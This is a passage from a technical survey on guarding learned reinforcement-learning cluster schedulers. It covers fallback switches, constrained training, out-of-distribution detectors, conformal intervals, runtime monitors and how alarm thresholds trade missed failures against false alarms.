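3. In the constrained problem, an action that might lead to a doomed state is worth minus infinity, so it cannot beat the best policy's choice. The remaining actions could not beat that choice in the original problem either.

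The guard could exclude the best scheduling policy. The simulated servers' speeds ranged from 0.15 to 1.05, so a server at the top of the range clears 120 requests in about the time that one at the bottom needs for 17. A good policy might therefore let the fast server's queue reach 120, which the guard forbids.

A more basic problem is that the simulation draws arrivals from a Poisson process, which sets no upper limit on how many requests can arrive in a short time. A large enough burst would push a queue past 100 under any policy. Because such a burst can follow any state, every policy has a value of minus infinity, and the theorem can't be used to tell a good policy from a bad one. The experiment avoids this because its penalty is finite and the fallback can bring the system back, but the proof doesn't cover this setup. With a finite penalty, training may produce a policy that triggers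 the fallback less often but has somewhat longer response times.

### Can the guarded policy do worse than the fallback?

The design by Mao and colleagues supports the claim that queues cannot grow without limit while the servers have enough capacity. This is weaker than their claim that a policy with training wheels never performs worse than the fallback, because the fallback takes over only after a queue has grown and might have prevented that growth.

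Suppose each server handles 10 requests a second and the fallback alone would keep about three requests in each queue. A faulty policy sends 30 requests a second to one server. After five seconds, that server's queue reaches 100, and the last request in it will wait ten seconds instead of about a third of a second. The fallback then takes over and sends new requests elsewhere, and the queue drains in ten seconds. Switching limits the severity of each episode, but if the policy is still faulty when it regains control, the cycle repeats every 15 seconds and the server's queue averages 50 requests instead of three.

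A policy can also be worse than the fallback without ever triggering it. A policy that holds every queue at 90 requests satisfies the safety condition, but users wait about 30 times as long as under the fallback. Mao and colleagues suggest a different safety condition that could catch this. An operator could always let a heuristic handle part of the traffic and treat the policy as unsafe when it does much worse than the heuristic. This reduces performance somewhat whenever the policy is better than the heuristic.

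How well the fallback can recover also depends on the kind of work. Web requests finish in milliseconds, so a bad placement soon stops mattering. But if the policy has filled every large machine with week-long jobs, the fallback must either wait for them to finish or kill them. Mao and colleagues accordingly recommend their method for systems where each action's effect fades over time. Even for short requests, the capacity assumption can fail after the switch if clients resend unanswered requests.

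Some guards hand over control when the policy appears uncertain, before any queue has grown.

### Workloads that change and return

A policy that keeps learning can also suffer from catastrophic forgetting, in which long training on one workload makes its network lose what it learned about earlier ones. *How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022), partly by the same researchers, extends the switch to deal with this. It adds a separate "expert" policy for each type of workload and a detector that identifies the current type. Each expert explores only once, protected by the fallback scheduler, when its workload type first appears. It resumes where it left off if that type returns.

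The researchers tested the framework on stragglers, jobs that take far longer than they should. In their simulation, one job in ten took ten times its normal time, and arrival patterns came from a real company's web services. The program always sent a job to the shortest of ten queues. To reduce the 95th-percentile response time, the policy chose a hedging timeout between 3 and 300 milliseconds, or no hedging, every half-second. The guard turned hedging off when any queue passed 50 jobs and returned control to the policy once every queue had fewer than three.

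In this set-up, an unguarded policy can be unable to recover. Once the queues are so long that every job takes more than 300 milliseconds, every job outlasts even the longest timeout. The program then duplicates every job whichever timeout the policy chooses, and only turning hedging off will drain the queues. Training in advance did not solve the problem of unfamiliar workloads. On one workload, a policy trained on another service's traffic had a 95th-percentile response time 188% higher than one trained for that workload. On another, it was 38% higher.

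The detector classified workloads by arrival rate and job size, and Hamadanian and colleagues found that an error rate of 10% did not reduce performance. The value of separate experts depended on how quickly the workloads changed:

| Approach | Each workload lasts as long as training takes | Workloads change 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| One policy that also observes arrival rate and job size | Forgets earlier workloads | Matches the experts |
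| Separate experts without that information | Perform well | Perform worse, because the detector's data are out of date |
| Separate experts with that information | Perform well | Perform well |

With fast changes, a single policy meets every workload during training and has no chance to forget any of them.

Real traffic may have no clear boundaries between types. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* reports tests on a trace that changed smoothly over a day and on one with frequent jumps. On the smooth trace, the framework's response times were on average 22% better than a single policy's, and at best twice as good. A general-purpose change detector created hundreds of policies at its default settings, and even after tuning it did no better than the single policy. All the methods had the same fallback, so these results measure the benefit of the detector and experts,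 not of switching to the fallback. The researchers also fitted their detector to the trace itself, which an operator facing new traffic could not do.

In a second application, video streaming, the guard instead limited the policy at first to choosing the picture quality for parts of the video where a mistake could do no damage. A default rule made the other choices. The policy gained control of riskier decisions as it improved. A cluster operator could similarly start by letting the policy schedule only jobs that can wait.

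A year later, Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2023) presented a method that does not need labelled workloads in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments*. They showed that slightly raising a change detector's sensitivity made it report 34 changes in a smoothly varying signal, none of them meaningful. Their method instead trains a single policy on recent data and limits how much each update can alter its decisions under clearly different past conditions. This requires only a measure of how different two conditions are, and the policy performed about as well as one trained in advance on all the conditions. But the scores exclude an initial period of exploration, when an untrained policy does the most damage, so an operator would still need a fallback.

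### Rapid switching

If the switch uses the same threshold to take control from the policy and to return it, control can pass back and forth continually. Suppose the faulty policy, which adds 20 requests a second to one queue, is paired with a fallback that removes 10 a second. The switch checks the queue every second, takes control from the policy at 100 requests and returns it below 100. Starting from 90 requests, the policy raises the queue to 110 in one second, and the fallback needs two seconds to bring it back to 90. Control switches 40 times a minute, and the queue stays at around 100.

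Separate thresholds for leaving and returning to the policy reduce switching. If the policy regains control only when the queue is empty, the system switches eight times a minute and the queue averages 50. The policy is in control a third of the time in both cases. The wider gap gives the fallback time to clear the backlog, but it does not fix the faulty policy.

Jäger and colleagues describe a similar problem in guards that correct individual commands to machines. Near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations turn the correction on and off, which makes the motion jerky and wears out parts. In a cluster, the harm would depend on what the scheduler controls. Alternating between two rules for choosing a queue does little harm. But if the policy sets 20 replicas and the fallback sets 30, each switch starts or stops ten replicas, and the switching can leave the service short of capacity.

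A busy cluster may take a long time to reach a very low return threshold. In the standard queueing model with ten identical servers, all ten are idle at once about every 30 average service times at half load, but only about every 1,600 at 90% load. A switch that waits for empty queues could therefore keep a good policy switched off for long periods at the loads where better scheduling matters most. The straggler experiments use a less strict rule, returning control when every queue is below three.

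The return can also depend on time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the trusted controller to keep control for a minimum period, long enough for the system to settle, because switching quickly between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable alone.

Another option, which Phan and colleagues describe, is to simulate the policy for a number of steps and return control to it only if no new handover would follow. In the example above, a simulation of five seconds or more would show the queue reaching 100, so the faulty policy would not regain control. The policy also continues to train in the background. At each step, a program simulates the result of the action the policy would have taken and penalises that action if it is unrecoverable. On a cluster, both techniques require a simulator that reproduces the overload.

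Early versions of Simplex never returned control after a handover. An operator could adopt a milder rule that keeps the fallback in charge after, for example, three handovers in an hour, until an engineer has examined the policy. This would suit a policy that has finished training. A strict limit would slow learning for a policy that trains on the live system, because it needs to regain control to improve.

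### Learning the limits during training

Constrained reinforcement learning tries to make a separate fallback unnecessary by teaching the policy to respect a limit. The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost $C$ to the reward. The cost might be the number of delayed jobs. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost, the problem is

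$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $d$ is the operator's limit. The usual method combines the two totals in a single formula, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. Training improves the policy under the current $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ if the cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below. The operator therefore chooses a limit, which has a practical meaning, instead of guessing a penalty.

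*Job Scheduling in Datacenters using Constraint Controlled RL* (Venkataswamy, 2022) applies this method to a data centre that runs on wind and solar power, where the number of working machines rises and falls with the supply. The reward is the value of the jobs it runs, and each delayed job adds to the cost at every time step. These aims conflict because a policy can increase its reward by running high-value jobs and leaving low-value ones waiting.

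The price follows a rule from control engineering, with one term for the present excess, one for the accumulated excess and one for any recent rise:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,e + K_I\,I + K_D\,D\big)$$

Here $e = J_C - d$, $I$ is the running sum of $e$ (never allowed below zero), and $D$ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. Suppose $K_P = 2$, $K_I = K_D = 1$ and the limit $d$ is 20 delayed jobs. If the cost has been steady at 20 and rises to 23, the Lagrange multiplier goes from 0 to 6 + 3 + 3 = 12. If the cost then falls to 21, the multiplier falls to 2 + 4 = 6, and when the cost returns to 20, the multiplier settles at 4. The accumulated term therefore keeps penalizing the policy for delayed jobs after the violation has ended. With $K_I = 0.01$, the multiplier would drop to 0.04 and the cost would probably rise again. Venkataswamy found much lower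 costs with $K_I = 1$ than with $K_I = 0.01$ when jobs arrived at 100% to 120% of the normal maximum rate.

In simulations with ten machines and a job log from a supercomputer, the learned scheduler earned 6% to 12% more than the heuristics at an 80% arrival rate and 5% to 10% more at 100% to 120%. Its delay costs stayed low as the load rose, but so did those of shortest-job-first, which needs no training. Venkataswamy gives no results for the same scheduler without the constraint, so the constraint's contribution to these results is unknown. Venkataswamy also tuned the three $K$ values by hand and found a workable limit by training without one, measuring the cost, and setting the limit below it. If the limit is too strict, the policy may learn nothing useful.

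Even when training succeeds, the constraint limits only the average cost. A policy with a cost of 1,000 in 99 runs out of 100 and 100,000 in the other averages 1,990, which satisfies a limit of 2,000. The constraint also covers only the conditions in training. If the request rate doubles afterwards, the penalty has no effect because it changes the policy only through learning, and no component blocks bad decisions. A switch to a simple scheduler would respond to the growing queue even if nobody had anticipated the change, and the simple scheduler would drain the queue if the cluster had enough spare capacity.

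Constrained training handles the policy that holds every queue at 90 requests better than the switch does. The switch never acts on that policy, but constrained training counts every delayed job against a limit and raises the penalty until the policy improves or training fails to meet the limit. An operator could use both methods together. Training wheels already penalizes time under the fallback through $\beta$, which Mao and colleagues fixed at 500. A program could instead adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the fallback active for, say, no more than 1% of the time, while the switch continued to handle overloads that the policy had not yet learned to avoid.

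## Detecting inputs and decisions outside the policy's training

A switch that monitors queue lengths acts only after a queue has grown. Traffic often changes before then, so a detector of unfamiliar conditions could hand control to the fallback scheduler earlier. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) formalized this problem in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The detector must use the policy's training data and the history $h_t$ of what the policy has observed in service up to time $t$ to classify the next decision, $\pi(h_t)$, as reliable or unreliable. It has no examples of the conditions that will make the policy's decisions unreliable.

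Rotman and colleagues proposed three signals:

- Unfamiliar states: recent observations are unlike those in the training data.
- Disagreement among policies: copies of the policy, trained in the same way from different random starting values, favour different actions.
- Disagreement among value estimates: several networks, each trained to predict the future reward of one policy, give different predictions.

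A monitor detects unfamiliar states from the policy's input and both kinds of disagreement from its output. Monitoring the output may leave the policy in charge when it handles new traffic well. It may also reveal that the policy learned badly from familiar data, which comparing inputs cannot do.

### Distance from the training data

Let $x$ be a list of measurements, such as processor use and queue length, and let $\mu$ be their average in the training data. The simplest score is the Euclidean distance from that centre. The Mahalanobis distance also uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together:

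$$d_E(x) = \lVert x - \mu \rVert, \qquad d_M(x)^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

Suppose that during training, processor use averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the queue averaged 100 jobs with a standard deviation of 20, and the two had a correlation of 0.9. One reading now shows 60% and 120 jobs, and another shows 60% and 80 jobs. Measured in standard deviations, both are at a Euclidean distance of 1.4 from the training average. The squared Mahalanobis distance is about 1 for the first reading and 20 for the second, because processors were rarely busy when the queue was short in training. High processor use with a short queue may mean that jobs have become heavier.

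Both distances assume that the data have a single centre. If a cluster runs at 10% at night and 80% during the day, the average may be 45%, and both distances would treat that level as perfectly familiar even though it never occurred. The distance to the nearest training observation avoids this error.

A one-class support vector machine avoids it too, by drawing a boundary around most of the training data. It computes

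$$f(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x) - \rho\Big), \qquad k(x_i,x) = \exp\!\big(-\gamma \lVert x_i - x\rVert^2\big)$$

where $k$ is close to 1 for training observations $x_i$ near $x$ and close to 0 for distant ones. The result is $+1$ inside the boundary and $-1$ outside. Training chooses the weights $\alpha_i$ and the offset $\rho$ so that the enclosed region is small, and the operator sets the largest share of training observations that may fall outside, such as 5%. On the cluster with day and night loads, the boundary can form two separate regions, with 45% in neither.

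To catch new sequences of familiar observations, detectors often summarise a recent window. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, use only two numbers for each measurement. One is its mean over the last $w$ steps. The other compares the latest reading $x_t$ with the rest of the window:

$$k_t = s \cdot \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_t - x_{t-i})^2\Big)$$

$s$ and $\sigma$ are scaling constants. In the earlier example of processor use that jumps between 30% and 90%, the mean stays at an ordinary 60% but $k_t$ falls sharply. A standard outlier detector then scores the two numbers. In simulated control tasks, this method was on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong earlier detectors, one of which computes 794 features per measurement. It needed about a six-hundredth of the computation.

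### Ensembles and Bayesian neural networks

An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same purpose. If $\pi_i$ are the policies in an ensemble and $\bar\pi$ is the average of their action probabilities, Rotman and colleagues measure disagreement by

$$U_\pi = \sum_i \sum_a \pi_i(a \mid h_t) \log \frac{\pi_i(a \mid h_t)}{\bar\pi(a \mid h_t)}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If two policies give machine A a probability of 0.9 and a third gives machine B 0.9, $U_\pi$ is about 1.0. If all three give both machines 0.5, $U_\pi$ is zero because the policies agree, even though the entropy of each policy is at its maximum.

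For value estimates $V_i$ with average $\bar V$, the measure is the total distance from the average:

$$U_V = \sum_i \lvert V_i(s_t) - \bar V(s_t) \rvert$$

Estimates of −390, −400 and −410 differ from their mean by a total of 20, while estimates of −200, −400 and −900 differ from theirs by a total of 800. A large total mainly reflects a lack of training data. Even if job durations are random, networks trained on plenty of them should estimate the same expected reward.

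A Bayesian neural network gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. Its prediction averages over all the weights $w$ that are plausible given the training data $D$:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Predictions vary more where the data leave the network's weights uncertain. The integral over possible weights is too hard to compute exactly for a large network, so a common approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network many times on the same input and switches off a different random set of units each time. The spread of the outputs is the uncertainty estimate. This method needs only one trained network, rather than the several that an ensemble needs.

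Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, tested a dropout detector in four simulated control tasks. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar case a higher score than a familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.88 for states that the policy had rarely visited, but between 0.38 and 0.67 when the researchers changed physical parameters such as gravity or mass. A change in gravity can leave each state looking normal and alter only what happens next, and a new type of server might do the same.

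Detecting such changes requires a model of transitions, which predicts the next state from the present state and action. A probabilistic ensemble dynamics model draws $K$ predictions from each of $M$ networks and scores the closest one:

$$z_t = \min_{m,k} \big\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1} \big\rVert^2$$

The score is high only if no prediction is close to the actual outcome. But the program can compute the score only after the cluster has carried out the action, so it cannot stop that action.

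### Conformal intervals and changing workloads

Conformal prediction turns the past errors of any forecaster into an interval around its next forecast. For a forecast of response time, the procedure is:

1. Collect $n$ past forecasts that played no part in training the forecaster, and compute each error $s_i = \lvert y_i - \hat y_i \rvert$.
2. Sort the errors and let $q$ be the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest.
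3. Report the next forecast as $\hat y \pm q$.

With 99 past errors and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest error. If $q$ is 20 milliseconds and the forecast is 120 milliseconds, the interval runs from 100 to 140 milliseconds. A guard could reject any action whose interval extends beyond the SLO.

The interval contains the true value with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This argument holds for any distribution and any forecaster, however poor, but it relies on exchangeability, so the common statement that conformal guarantees hold for any data is only partly true.

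This argument no longer holds when the workload shifts. If traffic doubles and half of the new errors exceed 20 milliseconds, the "90%" interval is right only half the time, and the procedure does not detect the drop. *Weighted Conformal Clustering* (2026) explains that intervals are too narrow under distribution shift because new errors tend to be larger than the old ones.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a bound on the loss. In the notation of *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), it is

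$$\Pr(\text{interval contains } y_{n+1}) \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i\, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i), \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}$$

The weights $w_i$, between 0 and 1, let the operator count recent data more heavily. $Z$ is the whole sequence of past and new data, and $Z^i$ is that sequence with past item $i$ and the new item swapped. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ between their distributions is 0 if the swap makes no difference and 1 if the swapped sequence can always be told apart from the original. With 99 equally weighted errors and every distance at 0.05, the guarantee falls from 90% to about 85%. With every distance at 0.5, it falls to about 40%. The bound shows why the guarantee weakens, but the operator can't calculate by how much on a live cluster because the distances are unknown.

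Other weights can restore the full guarantee if the operator knows how the data have changed. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes a method for covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the outcome for a given input keeps the same distribution. The method weights each past error by how much more common its input has become. More visitors to the same service might fit this case, but slower servers would not. The method also needs past data on similar inputs. With 99 past errors of weight 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$, a new input that has become more than 11 times as common gets an infinitely wide interval, which is valid but doesn't help a guard choose an action.

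A further difficulty is that a scheduler's decisions affect the loads it observes next. Standard covariate shift assumes that new inputs do not depend on earlier data. A version of the method allows one step of such dependence, but a scheduler adds more at every step. In principle, a guarantee exists for any joint distribution of past and new data, but it requires knowing that distribution, and nobody knows it for a cluster with a new workload.

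Even without a shift, the guarantee is an average over all conditions. If quiet hours make up 80% of the time, intervals that are always right in those hours and right half the time at the peak are still right 90% of the time overall.

Prashant and colleagues use conformal calibration to claim a guaranteed detection rate for unfamiliar transitions. Their detector treats a transition as familiar if a network's error in reconstructing it is below a limit set from familiar data. To claim a 95% detection rate, they set the limit at the 5th percentile of familiar errors, so a single network would raise an alarm on about 95% of familiar transitions. They therefore use five networks and raise an alarm only if all five errors exceed the limit, but if the errors were independent, about 77% of familiar transitions would still trigger an alarm. The guarantee also assumes that unfamiliar transitions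 produce errors at least as large as familiar ones, which calibration on familiar data cannot establish. Apart from the guarantee, the detector ranked transitions fairly well, with overall AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88.

### The video-streaming experiment of 2020

Rotman and colleagues compared their three signals in video streaming, where a player downloads a video in segments of about four seconds and chooses the picture quality of each one. The learned policy was Pensieve, and the fallback was a heuristic that chooses quality by how much video the player has already downloaded. The experiment is several years old and did not involve a cluster, but it compares the signals directly in a working system that switches from the learned policy to the fallback.

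Each segment added its bitrate $b$, a measure of picture quality, to the video's score. The score fell by $\mu f$ if the video froze for $f$ seconds while the segment downloaded, where $\mu$ is the penalty per second. It also fell by the size of any change in bitrate from the previous segment.

The researchers used six datasets of network speeds. Two came from mobile networks in Norway and Belgium, and a program generated the other four from probability distributions. They trained Pensieve on each dataset and tested it on all six, which gave six matched pairs of training and test data and 30 mismatched ones.

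The state detector was a one-class support vector machine. At each step, it received a sequence of pairs, each a mean and standard deviation of network speed, with the latest pair computed from the ten most recent speeds. The sequence contained five pairs for the real datasets and 30 for the artificial ones. After three consecutive alarms, the system switched to the heuristic.

For each kind of disagreement, the researchers trained an ensemble of five models. At every step they discarded the two outputs farthest from the average and measured the disagreement among the other three. The switch occurred when the variance of this measure over five steps stayed above a threshold for a set number of steps. They tuned these settings so that all three guarded versions scored equally well on matched data.

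On matched data, unguarded Pensieve beat the heuristic in all six cases, and the guarded versions performed between the two, so the guard reduced performance somewhat even when the data had not changed. On mismatched data, Pensieve usually did worse than the heuristic and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random.

All three guards improved Pensieve's worst, mean and median scores on the 30 mismatched pairs. The state detector had the highest worst-case and mean scores of the three, and the guard based on disagreement among value estimates had the highest maximum. The guard based on disagreement among policies had a slightly higher median than the other two but averaged below random choice, so a few very bad failures must have pulled its mean down.

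Rotman and colleagues conjecture that equally good policies may make different decisions. For example, one scheduler may fill machines in order while another spreads jobs out. Their disagreement is then high even on the training data. Matching the other guards' performance on that data therefore requires a high threshold, which misses real problems. Value networks avoid this because they all estimate the reward of the same policy, which has one correct value. Rotman and colleagues did not test the conjecture separately.

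The ranking is only weak evidence about cluster schedulers. The 30 pairs share six training sets and one video, and two of the artificial datasets come from the same type of distribution and differ only in scale. The state detector also had an easy task, because network speed is the main outside condition that affects a video player. A cluster scheduler faces changes in arrival rates, job sizes, hardware and the dependencies between stages. *On the Role of DAG topology in Energy-Aware Cloud Scheduling* (2026) examines how graph-network schedulers, a family that includes Decima, fail when the shape of the job graphs or the mix of machines is unfamiliar. A detector that observed only arrival rates and job sizes would miss both kinds of change.

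The state detector also trained much faster, in less than eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each policy and about four hours for each value network. All three methods took at most 4 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for a scheduler that makes a decision every few seconds.

### Monitoring learned schedulers on a chip

In *Runtime Monitoring of ML-Based Scheduling Algorithms Toward Robust Domain-Specific SoCs*, Goksoy, Kanani and colleagues (2024) tested a monitor on two learned schedulers that assign small tasks to the parts of a specialised chip. One scheduler learned by imitating a slower, trusted scheduler, and the other by reinforcement learning. The simulated chip had eight general-purpose cores and eight accelerators, and ran six radio and communications programs.

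Their monitor asks how much the policy could still learn from recent decisions. For each decision $z$ in a batch of $M$, it computes the gradient $g_z$, the direction in which training would adjust the policy. It then computes a measure called coherence:

$$\alpha_M = M \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[g_z] \cdot \mathbb{E}[g_z]}{\mathbb{E}[g_z \cdot g_z]}$$

Coherence is $M$ when all the gradients are the same and zero when they cancel out. When the gradients agree, the policy is repeatedly making the same kind of error, as it would with an unfamiliar program. If coherence exceeds a threshold, the system can switch to the trusted scheduler or retrain the learned one.

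The researchers used batches of 1,024 decisions and repeatedly replaced familiar programs with one that the scheduler had not trained on.

| | Imitation scheduler | Reinforcement-learning scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Batches tested | 14,988 | 4,853 |
| Batches the scheduler handled poorly | 9,248 | 827 |
| Batches the monitor classified correctly | 98.4% | 88.8% |
| Share of poorly handled batches it missed | about 1% | about 36% |
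| Average speed-up from retraining | 4.2 times | 1.3 times |

Goksoy and colleagues report that the monitor missed failures in 0.59% of all batches for the imitation scheduler and 6.2% for the reinforcement-learning scheduler. The 6.2% amounts to more than a third of the reinforcement-learning scheduler's failures. About a third of the monitor's alarms for that scheduler were false, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right for 83% of batches. The imitation scheduler is easier to monitor because the trusted scheduler supplies a correct answer for each decision, while reinforcement learning supplies only a reward.

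The reinforcement-learning scheduler handled five of the six programs well even without training on them, and coherence stayed low for those five. A detector based only on distance from the training data might have raised needless alarms for them. On the sixth program, coherence rose from near zero to more than 20. The average running time fell because its tasks were shorter, so an operator watching only running times would have seen what looked like an improvement, even though retraining the scheduler made the program about 1.5 times as fast.

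This monitor needs the results of many completed tasks. That is a small problem on a chip, where analysing a batch takes about 118 milliseconds, but a cluster scheduler that makes one decision every three seconds would take 51 minutes to fill a batch of 1,024, and longer if the jobs were long. Goksoy and colleagues suggest using their monitor with Decima but did not test the combination.

### Small changes and late alarms

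More recent tests show that no single detector suits every kind of change. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, ran eight detectors on nine faults in a simulated spacecraft landing. They introduced each fault a third of the way through the run, leaving 334 steps to detect it. The table gives averages over all nine faults.

| Detector | AUROC | Steps until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
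| Probabilistic ensemble dynamics model | 0.87 | 272 |
| Statistics of a recent window | 0.84 | 49 |
| Disagreement among transition models | 0.72 | 132 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.65 | 109 |

The dynamics model was best at ranking faulty steps above normal ones, but it was slow to raise an alarm because its threshold was the largest error on normal data. A cluster could be badly overloaded before the alarm was raised.

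Late observations were among the hardest faults to detect. The best AUROC was 0.70, and a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the late observations would also have flagged 85% of the normal ones. On a cluster, checking each observation's age against a limit is a much simpler way to catch this fault.

Small changes are also hard to detect. The dynamics model's AUROC was 0.61 when Mittag and colleagues made each movement of the spacecraft 15% larger than normal, and 0.93 when they made it 2.2 times as large. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) reports the same pattern for a different detector, which became nearly perfect at finding unfamiliar actions as the disturbance grew. A slow rise in traffic may therefore cause harm well before a detector can distinguish it from normal variation.

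A detector can look much better than it is if the test compares faulty and normal steps from different points in a run. One of the eight detectors had an AUROC of 0.90 when Mittag and colleagues compared steps after the fault with steps before it. Its AUROC was only 0.54 when they compared the same steps with normal steps from the same point in a run, because its scores rose towards the end of every run, with or without a fault. Cluster traffic follows a daily cycle, so a test that compares a failure at noon with normal operation at midnight would have the same flaw.

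### Detecting change and preventing accidents

Haider and colleagues measured whether alarms in their robot-arm tests came early enough to prevent accidents. They counted an accident when the arm dropped its load on the floor or from more than 10 centimetres onto the table. They replayed each accident, stopping the arm one step earlier each time, until they found the last moment at which stopping would have prevented it. On average, the arm had to stop between 10 and 20 steps before the accident, depending on what had changed. An operator with a good simulator could use the same method to find how early a fallback scheduler must take over.

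The table shows the share of all accidents for which each detector raised an alarm in time. With the moving box, stopping could have prevented only 27 of the 68 accidents, so no detector could have scored above 40% there.

| Change | Distance to nearest training state | Prediction of a sequence of states | Dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| Heavier box | 10% | 13% | 43% |
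| Ball instead of box | 58% | 69% | 81% |
| Box near the table's edge | 92% | 67% | 75% |
| Moving box | 18% | 32% | 29% |

The distance detector nearly always failed on the heavier box, because that box looks normal until the arm tries to lift it. It was the best of the three detectors for a box near the edge. All three had AUROCs of at least 0.97 for the ball, but two of them often raised the alarm only after the arm had dropped it.

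Harmless changes triggered many of the alarms. With the box near the edge, the robot still succeeded in 89 of 100 attempts. The distance detector caught most of the accidents there, but it also raised an alarm in 86% of the cases that needed no intervention. If a cluster switched to its fallback scheduler that often, it would lose most of the benefit of the learned scheduler.

### Confident errors on familiar inputs

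A monitor can also fail in the opposite way, by raising no alarm when the policy is wrong. Five copies of a scheduler trained in the same simulator learn the same mistakes. If the simulator leaves out Spark's delay in moving executors, all five will move them too often, so their decisions will agree. Their value networks' estimates will agree too, because the networks learned from the same faulty rewards. A state detector won't respond either, because the jobs and queues are familiar. A transition model trained on the real cluster could reveal the missing delay, but one trained in the simulator could do so only once the scheduler was in service and the model's predictions began to fail.

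Prashant and colleagues make the related point that a network may be confident about a state's value even though the transition to that state was very unlikely under the training conditions. Its confidence is based on those conditions, which may no longer hold.

A monitor that predicts violations directly, such as Zolfagharian and colleagues' SMARLA, learns from past runs labelled safe or unsafe, so it need not flag a harmless input just because it is new. However, SMARLA groups similar states using the policy's own estimates of future reward. It treats two states as the same if, for every action, those estimates fall in the same interval. If a policy wrongly gives an overloaded cluster the same estimates as a quiet one, the monitor cannot tell them apart.

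## Setting the alarm threshold: missed failures against lost performance

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator has to choose the score at which the guard intervenes. Any threshold allows two kinds of error. A missed failure is a harmful decision that the guard lets through. A false alarm is an intervention against an acceptable decision, and the cluster loses whatever performance the learned scheduler would have gained over the fallback.

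Let $u$ be the score of a decision and $\tau$ the threshold. The hit rate $h$ and the false-alarm rate $f$ are

$$h(\tau) = \Pr(u \ge \tau \mid \text{harmful}), \qquad f(\tau) = \Pr(u \ge \tau \mid \text{harmless})$$

A lower threshold catches more failures and raises more false alarms. Plotting $h$ against $f$ for every threshold gives a trade-off curve that runs from a guard that never intervenes to one that always does. The AUROC is the area under this curve, so it includes thresholds that no operator would choose, such as one that flags half of all harmless decisions.

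When a failure lasts for some time, the hit rate needs a time limit. *Targeted Event Detection* (2010) counts an event as detected if the score passes the threshold at least once within $W$ steps of the event's start. Under this rule, alarms raised at random with probability $\alpha$ per step have a hit rate of $1-(1-\alpha)^W$. If $\alpha$ is 1% per second and the limit is one minute, random alarms catch 45% of overloads, so a monitor with the same false-alarm rate and hit rate is no better than chance.

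### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose a scheduler makes a million decisions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its guard catches 95% of the harmful decisions and has a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Harmful decisions | Harmless decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard intervenes | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Guard does not intervene | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, or 0.94%. In general, if $b$ is the share of decisions that are harmful, the chance that a flagged decision is harmful is

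$$p = \frac{h\,b}{h\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Catching all 100 failures would raise $p$ only to 0.99%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued on these grounds that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for detectors of computer break-ins. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors of break-ins still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, though a rare few reached 1 in 1,000.

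Rare failures also distort the probabilities that a monitor reports. An engineer with few examples of failure may train a monitor on equal numbers of harmful and harmless decisions. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how to correct such a monitor's estimate $p$ when the share of harmful cases changes from $b$ to $b'$. In terms of odds, the correction is

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

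If the monitor trained on balanced data reports a 99% chance of harm, the odds are 99 to 1. If one decision in 10,000 is harmful in service, the corrected odds are 99 to 9,999, or a chance of about 1%. The correction assumes that harmful and harmless decisions each look the same in service as in training.

### The break-even rule

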